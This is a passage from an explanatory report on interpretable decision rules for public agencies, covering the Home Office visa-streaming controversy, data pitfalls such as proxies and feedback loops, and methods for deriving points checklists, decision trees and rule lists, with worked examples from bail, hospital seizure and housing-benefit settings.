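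In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. They alleged that officials scrutinised applicants from a listed country more closely and refused more of them, and that these refusals counted as adverse events, which kept the country on the list. Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* quotes the charity describing this as a feedback loop driven by "biased enforcement and visa statistics". UK Human Rights Blog compares the tool to reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from the results of its own actions. A loop can also arise without such an algorithm, whenever staff update a list from refusal figures.

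Foxglove also argued that a red rating itself made officials more likely to refuse, and pointed to the gap between the approval rates. The gap is weak evidence, because any tool that correctly picked out poor applications would produce one even if officials ignored the colours. To separate the two explanations, the department would have had to give officials some applications without ratings and compare the results.

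Foxglove also cited the inspector's report, which, according to UK Human Rights Blog, it said had found that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool". Bolt, the inspector, had warned only of a risk that it would become one. But he also reported that when inspectors disputed certain decisions, managers appeared to use the ratings to justify them, which gives the allegation some support.

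The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory and said it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the court heard the case. If refusals counted as the blog describes, the design could have created a feedback loop that kept countries on the list, but no court ruled on whether this had happened.

An agency in this position could stop counting refusals and use only what visitors did after they arrived. It would then know nothing about the people it had refused, and its information about the others would depend on the quality of its outcome records. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) reports that the Home Office still counts some refusals. Its list of nationalities is now based on asylum claims and on refusals for reasons such as false documents. This is an improvement because a forged bank statement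 is evidence about a particular applicant, whereas an ordinary refusal may rest on an official's doubts.

A feedback loop is still possible. The newer sorting tool sends some applications for extra checks, which uncovered 80 to 100 forgeries in Croydon in one week. That was notably more than before, which is evidence that the checks work. But the figures leave out forgeries that nobody looks for, so the nationalities that officials check most will tend to have the most refusals for forgery. Checking documents from a random sample of all applicants would allow a fair comparison, but it would delay people whom nobody suspects.

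### Features that mislead

When a feature causes trouble, the simplest remedy is to drop it. The Home Office did this with nationality in August 2020. According to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*, it promised to finish a redesign by 30 October. In the meantime, staff applied four criteria by hand:

- The applicant had travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived in one of certain European countries, in the past five years.
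- The trip would cost the applicant no more than 10 per cent of a year's income.
- The applicant or a financial sponsor had been in work for two years.
- The stay would last less than a month.

An application that met at least three of these counted as "non-complex" and went to a more junior official. In October 2021 the department brought back a list of nationalities whose applications officials could examine more rigorously. Software now does part of the sorting. When Neal's inspectors examined it at the end of 2022, 41 of its risk profiles, which together covered 21 nationalities, sent applications to the complex queue.

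Dropping a feature makes the rules less accurate if it was a good predictor, and other features may carry much of the same information. Many of the risk profiles used an applicant's location. Neal warned that location may be closely linked to religion or ethnic origin, which would make it a *proxy*, a feature that stands in for another. A department could delete ethnic origin from its data and still treat an ethnic group differently because most of that group live in one region.

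Analysts can test for a proxy by running the rule on past cases, but only if they know which group each person belongs to. The Home Office held data on visa applicants' age, sex and nationality but not their religion, so it could not measure whether its profiles affected one religion more than another. Collecting that information would make the test possible, but applicants might reasonably object to telling a visa department their religion.

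Officials may also record the same fact in different ways. The Home Office's software searched application forms for place names, and Neal pointed out that applicants may differ in how they spell a name converted from another alphabet. One profile covered everyone born in a region of tens of thousands of square kilometres. The inspectors doubted that the department had entered every town and village there. If any were missing, the profile might match one person but not their neighbour.

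Income was another difficulty because staff typed it in by hand and converted foreign currencies themselves, while working to targets of 50 or 70 applications a day. In Liverpool, a team leader had emailed staff telling them to leave out extra income from investments, family or friends, even if the applicant had declared it. An algorithm that learned from such records could treat an office's habits as differences between applicants. Officials complained of growing numbers of errors, and one had "no faith" in the results. But the inspectors judged that the software had correctly sorted 99 of the 100 applications in their own sample, although staff should later have moved three of those to the other queue.

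Common definitions and drop-down lists would make future records more consistent, but not old ones. The agency must therefore either wait until it has enough new records or leave the feature out.

Another mistake is to learn from facts that enter the file only after the decision. Suppose the housing agency's records show whether a claim has payslips attached. In the past, officials requested payslips when they were already suspicious, so the algorithm finds that claims with payslips have more overpayments. The pattern is real but useless for a new claim, because no official has requested payslips yet. Worse, a rule based on it would penalise careful claimants who send payslips without being asked.

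The St. Louis records need similar care because one of the features was waiting time. If this means the whole wait until a household entered a service, a caseworker would not know it when deciding where to send the household. A usable rule would have to refer to the wait so far. In general, an agency can avoid this problem by training the algorithm on each file as it stood just before the decision. But many databases overwrite old entries, so the agency may have to start saving dated copies and wait for them to accumulate.

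Finally, the records may contain too few people from some groups. Suppose only 40 of the housing agency's 50,000 past claims came from foster carers, and four of those involved overpayments. The rate is 10 per cent, but two more overpayments would have raised it to 15 per cent and two fewer would have lowered it to 5 per cent. A rule that singled out foster carers could therefore depend on two or three claims.

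Analysts can set a minimum number of records for any group that a rule mentions, and treat members of smaller groups like everyone else. If foster carers fall below that minimum, the rules will miss anything that is different about them, such as an allowance that officials regularly misread. The agency could check more foster carers' claims to look for such differences, but it would be giving them extra scrutiny only because there are so few of them.

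## Deriving a points checklist

Once an agency has chosen its records and its target, it must decide which features get points and how many. Jung and colleagues derived their bail checklist with a method they call *select, regress and round*. The method runs almost instantly in free statistical software, and an analyst can explain each step to the officials who will use the result.

### From records to points

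The analyst first limits how many features the checklist can have and how many points each can carry. She also turns quantities into yes-or-no facts, for example by replacing a claimant's age with "under 30", "30 to 49" and "50 or over".

In the *select* step, the software tests each feature on its own and keeps the best predictor of the target. It then adds whichever feature most improves the prediction, and repeats this until it reaches the limit on the number of features. This is quick, but it can miss two features that predict well only together.

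In the *regress* step, the software fits a *logistic regression* to the selected features. This gives each feature a *coefficient*, which is positive if the feature goes with a higher risk and negative if it goes with a lower one. To estimate the risk in a case, the software adds up the coefficients that apply, plus a constant, and converts the total *t* into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t). Jung and colleagues use the *lasso*, a version of logistic regression that pulls every coefficient towards zero so that chance patterns in the records have less influence.

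*Round.* The software multiplies all the coefficients by the same number, so that the largest one (ignoring minus signs) becomes the maximum number of points. It then rounds each result to the nearest whole number:

points = round(maximum points × coefficient ÷ largest coefficient)

Suppose the housing agency allows three features and at most three points per feature. The software selects an earlier overpayment, varying wages, and five or more years on the allowance. The last of these is associated with lower risk. The largest coefficient is 1.2, so the software multiplies every coefficient by 3 ÷ 1.2, or 2.5.

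| | Earlier overpayment | Varying wages | Five years on the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| After multiplying by 2.5 | 3 | 2 | −1.25 |
| Points | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Daniel was overpaid once and has received the allowance for six years. His coefficients add to 0.7 and his points to 2. Mei is a new claimant whose wages vary, so her coefficients add to 0.8 and her points to 2. The regression ranks Mei slightly above Daniel, but they tie on the checklist because rounding made his long record count for a little less. If the constant in the regression is −2.5, the estimated risks are 14 per cent for Daniel and 15 per cent for Mei, so the agency loses very little by treating them alike.

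Rounding can also remove a feature. A fourth feature with a coefficient of 0.15 would come to 0.375 after multiplying, and round to zero. With a maximum of ten points it would round to 1, but the checklist's points would then be 10, 7, −4 and 1, which are harder to add in one's head. Jung and colleagues recommend trying several small maximums and comparing the results, since people have to judge how much accuracy to give up for a simpler checklist.

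The last step is to set a threshold. The analyst counts how often past claims with each score involved an overpayment, and the agency decides which scores should lead to a check.

### Two features against 64

The bail study used 165,000 cases of non-violent offences from a large urban prosecutor's office, which judges heard between 2010 and 2015. Each record held 49 features about the charges and 15 about the defendant. Of the defendants released without bail, 15 per cent missed a court date. The researchers fitted the regression only to defendants whom judges had released, so the selective labels problem affects the points as well as the estimates of how well they work.

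With the two features that remained after the discussions with prosecutors, the method produced this checklist:

| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31 to 50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

The researchers set the threshold at 3.5. A 19-year-old who has never missed a court date has three points, so the recommendation is release. A 25-year-old who has missed one court date has four points, so the recommendation is bail.

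To estimate this rule's effects, the researchers used the recorded outcome where the judge had done what the rule recommends, and a separate model's prediction where the judge had not. They estimated that the rule would release more people while missed court dates fell from 13.3 to 13.0 per cent. A random forest with all 64 features did almost exactly as well as the two-feature checklist. For nearly every one of the 23 judges with at least 1,000 cases, some statistical rule would have released more people than the judge did, with fewer missed dates.

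The comparison with judges depends on how much the judges saw that was not recorded. Jung and colleagues tested this by supposing that a hidden fact, such as a sympathetic manner, doubled a defendant's odds of release and either doubled or halved the odds of missing court. Their estimates typically moved by half a percentage point, which is more than the 0.3-point improvement in missed court dates. The study is therefore stronger evidence that courts could release more people with about the same rate of missed dates than that they could also lower that rate.

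The judges did badly in the comparison partly because their decisions were only loosely related to risk. They released young defendants who had missed two or more court dates about as often as older defendants who had missed one. Flight risk was the only risk the law in this jurisdiction allowed them to consider. Where judges must also consider public safety, a checklist derived from missed court dates would cover only part of their task.

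### Other datasets, and why crude points work

Jung and colleagues also tried the method on 21 public datasets, with tasks such as recognising poisonous mushrooms, malignant growths and bad credit risks. They measured accuracy by AUC, the ranking score from the St. Louis study. Checklists with up to five features and three points per feature averaged 0.87. Logistic regressions with every feature scored about the same, and random forests averaged 0.92. An earlier version of the study, *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017), reported the same averages for a slightly different set of 22 datasets.

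Rounding lowered performance by less than one percentage point compared with unrounded regressions that had the same number of features. The gap between the checklists and the random forests is more serious than it may look, because out of 100 pairs of cases, a checklist would put 13 in the wrong order and a random forest eight. Few of the datasets resemble an agency's caseload, and the researchers left out tasks such as image recognition, which people can't do from a list of features.

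Their explanation for the small loss treats the checklist as a noisy copy of the full regression. Dropping features and rounding coefficients moves each person's score up or down a little. If two people's scores are far apart, a small movement doesn't change their order, and most pairs are far enough apart. Assuming that the scores and the noise both follow bell curves, the researchers derive this formula:

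checklist AUC = Φ(Φ⁻¹(full AUC) ÷ √(1 + γ))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The quantity γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of scores among people with the same outcome. If the full regression has an AUC of 0.90 and γ is 0.5, the checklist's AUC is 0.85. In the public datasets γ averaged only 0.22, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.88. Dawes's equal weights did well for much the same reason.

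This explains why a checklist performs nearly as well as a regression, but it doesn't show that the regression was accurate. If the regression missed a pattern, the checklist will miss it too, and γ will still be small. The noise from rounding also affects similar people in the same way. Rounding gave Daniel slightly too little credit for his long record, and it would do the same to every long-standing claimant.

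### Searching for whole numbers directly

Some researchers object to rounding a fitted regression because the best whole-number checklist may not be close to the best regression. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Plain rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the strongest feature counts the same as two features about 60% as strong. Rescaling the coefficients to a maximum of three points before rounding gives 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which is much better but still ignores how the features work together.

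Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, instead search among whole-number checklists from the start. Their method, RiskSLIM, looks for the points that minimise

average loss + C₀ × number of features used

The *loss* is a penalty for bad predictions that grows steeply with misplaced confidence. If a checklist puts the risk of an overpayment at 90 per cent, the penalty is 0.11 if there was one and 2.3 if there wasn't. C₀ is the penalty for each extra feature, so a feature stays only if it lowers the average loss by more than C₀. The analyst also limits the points, typically to whole numbers from −5 to 5.

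With ten features and eleven possible point values for each, there are about 26 billion checklists. RiskSLIM avoids scoring them all by calculating the lowest loss that any checklist in a large group could have. If that loss is higher than the loss of the best checklist found so far, it discards the whole group. A completed search proves that no better checklist exists within the limits.

That proof is useful to an agency that has set its own conditions. Ustun and Rudin's examples include allowing at most three cut-offs for age, or limiting how much the share of people flagged may differ between two groups. If the best permitted checklist predicts poorly, the agency knows that its conditions are too strict for the data it has, and that a more skilful analyst could not have done better with the same conditions and features. It couldn't conclude this from a poor checklist produced by select,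 regress and round, because a better one might exist under the same conditions.

Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with several rounding methods on six datasets, limiting each checklist to five features. One dataset covered 22,530 people released from prison, and the task was to predict whether they would later be arrested. RiskSLIM's AUC was 0.699, compared with 0.692 for a method that rescaled and rounded much as Jung and colleagues did. The two differed more in *calibration*, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. RiskSLIM's predictions were off by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 24.2 for the rounded checklist.

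Errors in the predicted risks might not matter to an agency that only wants to rank claims, but they should concern one that tells officials "this score means a 60 per cent risk". Much of the error comes from putting the rounded points straight into the regression formula. Jung and colleagues avoid this by looking up how often past cases with each score had the outcome. On their public datasets, the resulting risks differed from those of a full lasso regression by about six percentage points on average.

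The two teams disagree about how much the direct search improves accuracy. Ustun and Rudin found larger gains on some tasks, such as an AUC of 0.760 against 0.700 for predicting which bank customers would open an account after a marketing call. Jung and colleagues compared their method with SLIM, a related program that Ustun and Rudin designed for yes-or-no decisions, and found that both classified 86 per cent of cases correctly on average.

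Part of the explanation is probably how each team chose features. Ustun and Rudin's rounding methods relied on penalties like the lasso's to cut the list to five features. A penalty heavy enough to do that also distorts the coefficients of the remaining features. Jung and colleagues choose the features first, so the lasso has fewer to eliminate. An agency with a modest budget could reasonably start with their method and use a direct search to check whether it misses anything.

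The search can be slow. Within 20 minutes, RiskSLIM proved that it had found the best checklist for only two of the six datasets. FasterRisk, from a team that includes Rudin, is faster but doesn't prove that its checklist is the best. It first finds good regressions with few features, then tries about 20 different multipliers for each and rounds the results. The housing example used only one multiplier, 2.5, and another might have fitted the records better.

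FasterRisk also rounds coefficients one at a time, accounting for the rounding it has already done. Suppose two features nearly always occur together and each has a coefficient of 1.5 after multiplying. Ordinary rounding could give each two points, for a total of four instead of three. FasterRisk can round one up and the other down, which keeps the total at three.

In their own tests, Liu and colleagues found that FasterRisk was more accurate than RiskSLIM and usually much faster. On one set of criminal justice records, RiskSLIM reached its 15-minute time limit whenever the checklist had more than two features.

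The most useful part of FasterRisk for a public body may be that it returns many checklists of similar accuracy. Liu and colleagues used it to derive checklists that predict whether a breast growth is malignant. Two of these share four of their five features. The fifth is an oval shape in one and an age of 45 or over in the other, and their AUCs on new patients were 0.853 and 0.859. Researchers call the full collection of models with nearly equal accuracy a *Rashomon set*. If the housing agency's collection included a checklist that didn't penalise people for moving, officials could choose it with almost no loss of accuracy.

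### A seizure score in hospitals

Hospital staff can use a points checklist to estimate a patient's risk of seizures. Most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions, so staff need an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to find them. Continuous recording finds more seizures than short sessions do, but it requires special equipment and trained staff. Ustun and Rudin used RiskSLIM to build a seizure score for intensive care, working with Massachusetts General Hospital. 2HELPS2B, a score of this kind, estimates the risk from EEG findings and the patient's history. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* explains that estimates based on a first recording may help doctors decide how long to continue monitoring.

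The score therefore directs scarce monitoring to the people most likely to need it, as the housing checklist does with payslip checks. But somebody has to interpret the EEG before anyone can add up the points. An agency could face the same difficulty if its checklist included a feature such as "unstable income", which two officials might judge differently.

*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied the score to 670 short recordings. Doctors had ordered more than three-quarters of them because of seizures or unexplained changes in consciousness, so the results may not apply to a ward that records every patient, where the average risk would probably be lower.

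Finding more cases also doesn't guarantee better outcomes. The review *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial in which 364 patients had either 30 to 48 hours of continuous recording or two 20-minute sessions. Continuous recording detected more abnormal activity, but about the same number of patients in each group died within six months. The trial didn't test the score, but a score used to direct monitoring can help patients only as much as the monitoring does.

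### Where adding points goes wrong

A checklist gives a feature the same points whatever else is true of the person. This fails when the link between a feature and the risk depends on another feature, which statisticians call an *interaction*. For example, a second job might raise the risk of an overpayment for employees, because they forget to declare it, while a second job with a regular payslip might lower the risk for self-employed people, because it makes part of their income easy to verify.

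| | No second job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 5% | 20% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 5% |

A checklist that only adds up points for these two features can't select both of the riskier groups without selecting others too. Self-employment would have to reach the threshold by itself, and so would a second job. A self-employed person with a second job would then have at least twice the points needed for a check, despite being low-risk. One of Jung and colleagues' public datasets has this kind of difficulty. The task is to tell whether White can win a chess endgame with a king and rook against a king, which depends on where the pieces stand relative to each other. All the models that only add up features did poorly.

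The agency can account for an interaction by adding a combined feature, such as "employee with a second job". But it has to suspect the interaction first, and each combined feature makes the checklist longer.

Cut-offs also make recommendations change abruptly. Under the bail checklist, a 30-year-old who has missed one court date has four points and a 31-year-old with the same record has three. The recommendation therefore changes from bail to release on the person's 31st birthday, although the risk surely doesn't change that day. Any rule with age bands will have such a jump, but a badly placed one does more harm. Jung and colleagues suggest splitting a quantity into three groups of equal size when nobody knows a better way to set the cut-offs. For the housing agency, that might put the cut-off at a monthly income of £900 when mistakes only become common above £1,000, where another benefit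 stops. Everyone in between would then get points for a risk they don't have.

RiskSLIM can choose the cut-offs itself from a long list of candidates. This makes a badly placed cut-off less likely, but with few records the software may choose one that fits a chance cluster of cases. Officials who know that the other benefit stops at £1,000 could suggest the right cut-off without any data.

### What the threshold decides

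The threshold depends on how bad the agency thinks each kind of mistake is. Suppose it considers a missed overpayment four times as bad as a needless check. If a claim's risk of overpayment is *p*, paying without a check has an expected harm of 4 × *p*, and checking has an expected harm of 1 × (1 − *p*). Checking is better when *p* is above 20 per cent. If a missed overpayment is nine times as bad, checking is better above 10 per cent. Daniel and Mei, at 14 and 15 per cent, would both be paid at once under the first threshold and both wait under the second, even though the evidence about them is the same.

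The bail rule contains a judgement of this kind. It recommends releasing defendants with three points, although about 20 per cent of the three-point defendants whom judges released missed a court date. Following it means accepting about one missed date for every four other people spared bail. The trade-off is slightly better than that, because 9 per cent of defendants for whom judges set bail still missed a date. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could agree on every number in the checklist and still disagree about whether to release this group.

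Small changes in a threshold can affect many people. In 2017 Jung and colleagues illustrated their method with a different checklist for the same court, which gave up to ten points per feature and had a threshold of 10.5. They estimated that judges using it would release 84 per cent of defendants and that 13.6 per cent would miss a court date, compared with 79 and 13.0 per cent for the version published in 2020. Across 165,000 cases, judges using the 2017 rule would release roughly 8,000 more people without bail, and roughly 1,000 more people would miss a court date. American courts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a points tool for pretrial decisions, also have to decide which scores should lead to release.

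An official who reads "release below 3.5" can't see any of this. The agency could print the expected numbers beside the threshold, including how many people at each score would have turned up anyway. Officials and the public could then debate whether the tradeoff is acceptable.

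## Deriving if-then rules and decision trees

A points checklist cannot pick out employees with a second job unless an analyst thinks of that combination beforehand. If-then rules and decision trees can, because a single rule can combine two conditions and each question in a tree depends on the previous answer. Finding good rules or a good tree is difficult because an algorithm could write an enormous number of them.

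### Building a tree one question at a time

Most tree-building programs are *greedy*, meaning they choose whichever question helps most at each step and never revise that choice. The best known is CART ("classification and regression trees"), which dates from 1984.

Suppose the housing agency gives CART the records of 1,000 claims, 200 of which involved an overpayment. CART tries every yes-or-no question that the features allow and measures how mixed the two resulting groups are, usually by *Gini impurity*, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of overpayments in a group. Impurity is 0 when every claim in a group turned out the same way and 0.5 when the group is evenly divided. Before any split, the 1,000 claims have an impurity of 0.32.

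| Question | Overpayments if yes | Overpayments if no | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the agency overpaid her before? | 120 of 200 claims | 80 of 800 claims | 0.24 |
| Do her wages vary? | 130 of 500 claims | 70 of 500 claims | 0.31 |

CART therefore puts earlier overpayments at the top of the tree. It then repeats the search within each group until the groups are too small or no question helps. The final groups are the tree's *leaves*, and the recommendation at each leaf is whatever was more common among its claims. A fully grown tree usually fits some chance patterns, so the program *prunes* it by cutting branches that add too little accuracy for their size. Analysts normally decide how much to prune by testing the tree on records the program has not used.

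Greedy building can miss patterns that trees should be good at capturing. In the earlier example, the agency overpays 5 per cent of employees without a second job and 5 per cent of self-employed people with one, but 20 per cent of everyone else. If each of the four groups has 200 claims, splitting them by type of work leaves an overpayment rate of 12.5 per cent on both sides. Splitting them by second job does the same, so neither question looks useful. If the rate is also 14 per cent among people who recently moved and 11 per cent among the rest, CART will split on moving first. If the agency limits the tree to two questions deep, each branch then has one question left, but separating the risky groups from the safe ones takes two.

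Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, prove that on some data a greedy tree does barely better than a coin toss, while a method that looks further ahead is almost always right. The gap is rarely that large on real records. The paper cites earlier comparisons in which the best possible trees beat greedy ones by one or two percentage points on average, and by as much as ten on some datasets.

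Greedy trees also tend to be larger than optimised ones, which makes them harder for officials to learn. For one classic test problem, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows a greedy CART tree with 16 leaves and an optimised tree with nine.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the tree that best fits the existing data, called the optimal tree, also does better on new cases, since it might fit chance patterns more closely. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) found that optimal trees were no more prone to this than greedy ones. The optimal trees were smaller and more accurate on average, and their advantage did not shrink with more data. But analysts had to tune settings such as the size limit carefully to get these results.

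### Searching for the best rule-set

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, a program that searches for the best *rule list*, an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first match decides the case. One of its lists predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It predicts reoffending first for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and then for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no reoffending for everyone else. A reader can see at once that the first rule predicts reoffending for every 18-year-old man, even one with no record.

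CORELS gives each list a score and looks for the lowest:

score = share of cases misclassified + penalty × number of rules

With a penalty of 0.01 per rule and 1,000 cases, each rule adds as much to the score as ten mistakes, so a new rule must remove more than ten mistakes overall to lower the score. In the housing data, paying every claim immediately would be a mistake in 200 cases, for a score of 0.20. The rule "if the agency has overpaid her before, check" catches 120 overpayments and wrongly flags 80 claims. That leaves 160 mistakes and a score of 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. A second rule that removed a net eight mistakes would raise the score to 0.172, so CORELS would leave it out. A second rule that removed a net 15 would lower the score to 0.165.

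The penalty is a share of the records, so with 50,000 claims the same 0.01 means that a rule must correct more than 500 errors to be included. The list could then have no rule about the agency's 40 foster carers, however different they were. Analysts can lower the penalty to allow for small groups, but the list will become longer and some of its rules may reflect chance patterns in the data.

The basic score also treats every mistake as equally bad, so checking a group can score better than paying it only if more than half of its claims involve overpayments. If a missed overpayment counts four times as much as a needless check, the share needed falls towards the 20 per cent worked out for the checklist. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presents GOSDT, a program that searches for trees, applies the penalty to each leaf and allows this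 kind of weighting. An agency whose target is rare should use such weights, or the program may produce a tree that never recommends action.

### How the search can be complete

With 1,000 possible conditions and lists of up to ten rules, there are about 10³⁰ candidate lists, too many to check one by one. Like RiskSLIM, CORELS can still finish its search because it eliminates huge groups of candidates without scoring them.

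The main argument CORELS uses to rule out lists depends on the order of their rules. Once a rule has matched a claim, no later rule can change the result, so any mistakes made by the first rules are permanent. Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.165, and another list begins with two rules that misclassify 150 of the 1,000 claims. Even if that list classified every other claim correctly, it would score at least 0.17, with 0.15 for the errors and 0.02 for the two rules. CORELS therefore discards it, along with every longer list that begins with the same two rules.

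The program can also discard any list containing a rule that correctly classifies a smaller share of cases than the penalty, which here means fewer than ten claims. Lists that open with the same conditions in a different order leave the same claims for later lines, so the program keeps only the most accurate order. With 100 conditions and up to five rules, this step alone cuts the number of lists to evaluate from about 9 billion to 390 million. Angelino and colleagues report that CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and needed about ten minutes to prove that no better one existed.

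If two claims have identical features but only one involved an overpayment, every rule-set will get one of them wrong. CORELS counts such cases to calculate a minimum error. This minimum is also useful to an agency, because a high one means that officials need facts that the records lack, such as the letter in Rosa's file.

GOSDT applies similar reasoning to trees. It also avoids repeating work when different series of questions lead to the same group of claims. Asking about earlier overpayments and then wages picks out the same claims as asking in the opposite order, so the program needs to find the best subtree for that group only once.

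### What the proof covers

A completed search proves that no permitted rule-set has a better score on these records, with these features, cut-offs and penalties. Other analysts who suspect that a better short rule-set exists in the same data therefore don't have to rely on the agency's assurance that it searched thoroughly.

The proof covers only the conditions that the analyst supplied. If her only income cut-offs were £900 and £1,200, the program could not choose £1,000, even if it was better. Analysts often supply only a few cut-offs to save time, for example by dividing the records into equal groups, as *ArborEnum* (2026) describes. Lin and colleagues constructed a small dataset to show that one common shortcut, excluding cut-offs between neighbouring cases with the same outcome, can reduce accuracy. The best tree was right 93.5 per cent of the time with every cut-off available and 92.2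 per cent with the shortcut.

The proof also doesn't correct skewed records. Officials at the housing agency had checked movers more often, so a perfect search of its files might prove that "moved in the past year" belongs in the best rule-set. Nor can the proof guarantee results on new claims, and many other trees may score almost as well as the best one.

### How large a problem the programs can handle

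In 2021 Rudin and colleagues put the limit for optimal trees at thousands of records and tens of yes-or-no features, if the analyst was willing to wait about ten minutes. Later programs have raised it considerably. Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025), in *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, introduced ConTree, which considers every possible cut-off for features such as income. They ran it on 16 public datasets with a limit of four hours. These four illustrate the range:

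| Dataset | Records | Features | Time, three questions deep | Time, four questions deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin in images | 196,045 | 3 | 10 seconds | 3.5 minutes |
| Rice varieties | 3,048 | 7 | 12 seconds | 37 minutes |
| Faults in steel plates | 1,552 | 27 | 55 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Eyes open or closed, from an EEG | 11,984 | 14 | 2.3 minutes | Over 4 hours |

The number of records affects the running time less than the number of features and cut-offs does. ConTree solved all 16 datasets at a depth of three and 12 of them at a depth of four. An agency's records may be easier if many of them are yes-or-no facts, which have only one possible cut-off each. The agency can also accept a tree that is provably within one percentage point of the best accuracy on the training data. On one dataset, this cut the time from over four hours to about three minutes.

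At a depth of three, ConTree's trees were on average 5 per cent more accurate than CART's on new cases. This exceeds the one or two points that Babbar and colleagues cite, possibly because a poor first question does more harm in a tree with so few questions.

An exact search that is stopped early can produce a worse tree than a greedy method. ConTree optimises one side of the tree before starting on the other, so an unfinished tree may be lopsided. In *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026) gave ConTree ten minutes to build trees five questions deep. On a dataset of telescope signals, its tree classified 73 per cent of new cases correctly, compared with 82 per cent for C4.5, a greedy program similar to CART. Their own program, which starts from a greedy tree and tries small departures from it before larger ones, reached 85 per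 cent. But C4.5 did best on the smallest dataset, which had only 720 training records.

Babbar and colleagues' program SPLIT saves time in another way, by searching thoroughly only near the top of the tree and at first making greedy choices below that. They found that greedy choices near the leaves do little harm, because few questions come after them. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds and SPLIT about ten, with similar accuracy.

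These limits should rarely matter to a public body that wants rules people can apply by hand. A tree four questions deep can have 16 leaves, which is already a lot for an official to remember. The agency can therefore usually run an exact, or at least near-exact, search and put its effort into the records instead.

### Lists, sets and trees for officials

The same records can yield rules in several forms, and some are easier to misread than others. A rule list for the housing agency might say:

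1. If the agency has overpaid the claimant before, check.
2. If she has received the allowance for five years or more, pay.
3. If her wages vary, check.
4. Otherwise, pay.

Daniel, who was overpaid once and has been on the allowance for six years, is checked under line 1. If someone swapped the first two lines while tidying the page, Daniel would be paid at once. Line 3 applies only to people not covered by the first two lines, so an official who remembers it as "varying wages, check" will check long-standing claimants whom the list would pay.

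Rule lists are compact. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) explains that they can express everything a decision tree can, and more, if each rule may combine as many conditions as the tree has levels. A tree is longer, but an official can follow one path through it without knowing the others.

The rules in a *decision set* have no order. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way of learning such sets in 2016. According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), software first collects combinations of conditions that occur often in the records. It then selects a set of short rules, balancing accuracy against ease of interpretation. The rules should overlap as little as possible, so that an official can read and apply each on its own.

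Overlap is hard to avoid entirely. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) notes that one popular method can produce largely overlapping rules because it chooses each rule without regard to the cases that earlier ones cover. If Daniel matches one rule for checking and another for paying, the official needs a way to decide. According to *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022), most methods that claim to produce unordered rules impose an implicit order on them. An agency that adopts a decision set should therefore print the tie-break rule and what to do when no rule matches.

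*Fast-and-frugal trees*, which come from research on human judgement, are simpler still. Every question has at least one answer that ends the process. For example, an official might first ask whether the agency has overpaid the claimant before, and check the claim if it has. If not, she asks whether the claimant's wages vary, and pays if they don't. Only the remaining claimants need a third question. Such a tree is easy to memorise and often takes seconds to apply, but it works only if each question can decide some cases by itself. It would fail in the example with second jobs, because knowing only whether a claimant is an employee, or only whether she has a second job, doesn't decide any case.

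### Choosing an action by its effect

The forms described so far usually predict an outcome. That is enough for deciding whom to ask for payslips, because a check finds an income figure that is already wrong, but not for changing what people do. For example, if the agency phones claimants to explain how to report a rise in income, the riskiest claimants may already know the rules and ignore them, while a call might help someone at lower risk who is confused. Angelino and colleagues warn that CORELS's lists cannot be used for policy-making, partly because they do not capture causes.

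A *policy tree* recommends the action with the best estimated effect. Athey and Wager worked out the theory in *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) for records of ordinary practice, where nobody assigned the actions at random. The analyst first estimates how much calling each past claimant would save. Suppose half of the claimants like Mei got a call. A model predicts an overpayment of £200 if she gets one and £260 if she doesn't, so the predicted saving is £60. She did get a call, and the agency overpaid her by £150, £50 less than predicted. Since only half of such claimants got a call, her result must also represent the other half, so the analyst divides the £50 by 0.5 to get £100. Adding this to the predicted saving gives Mei a score of £160.

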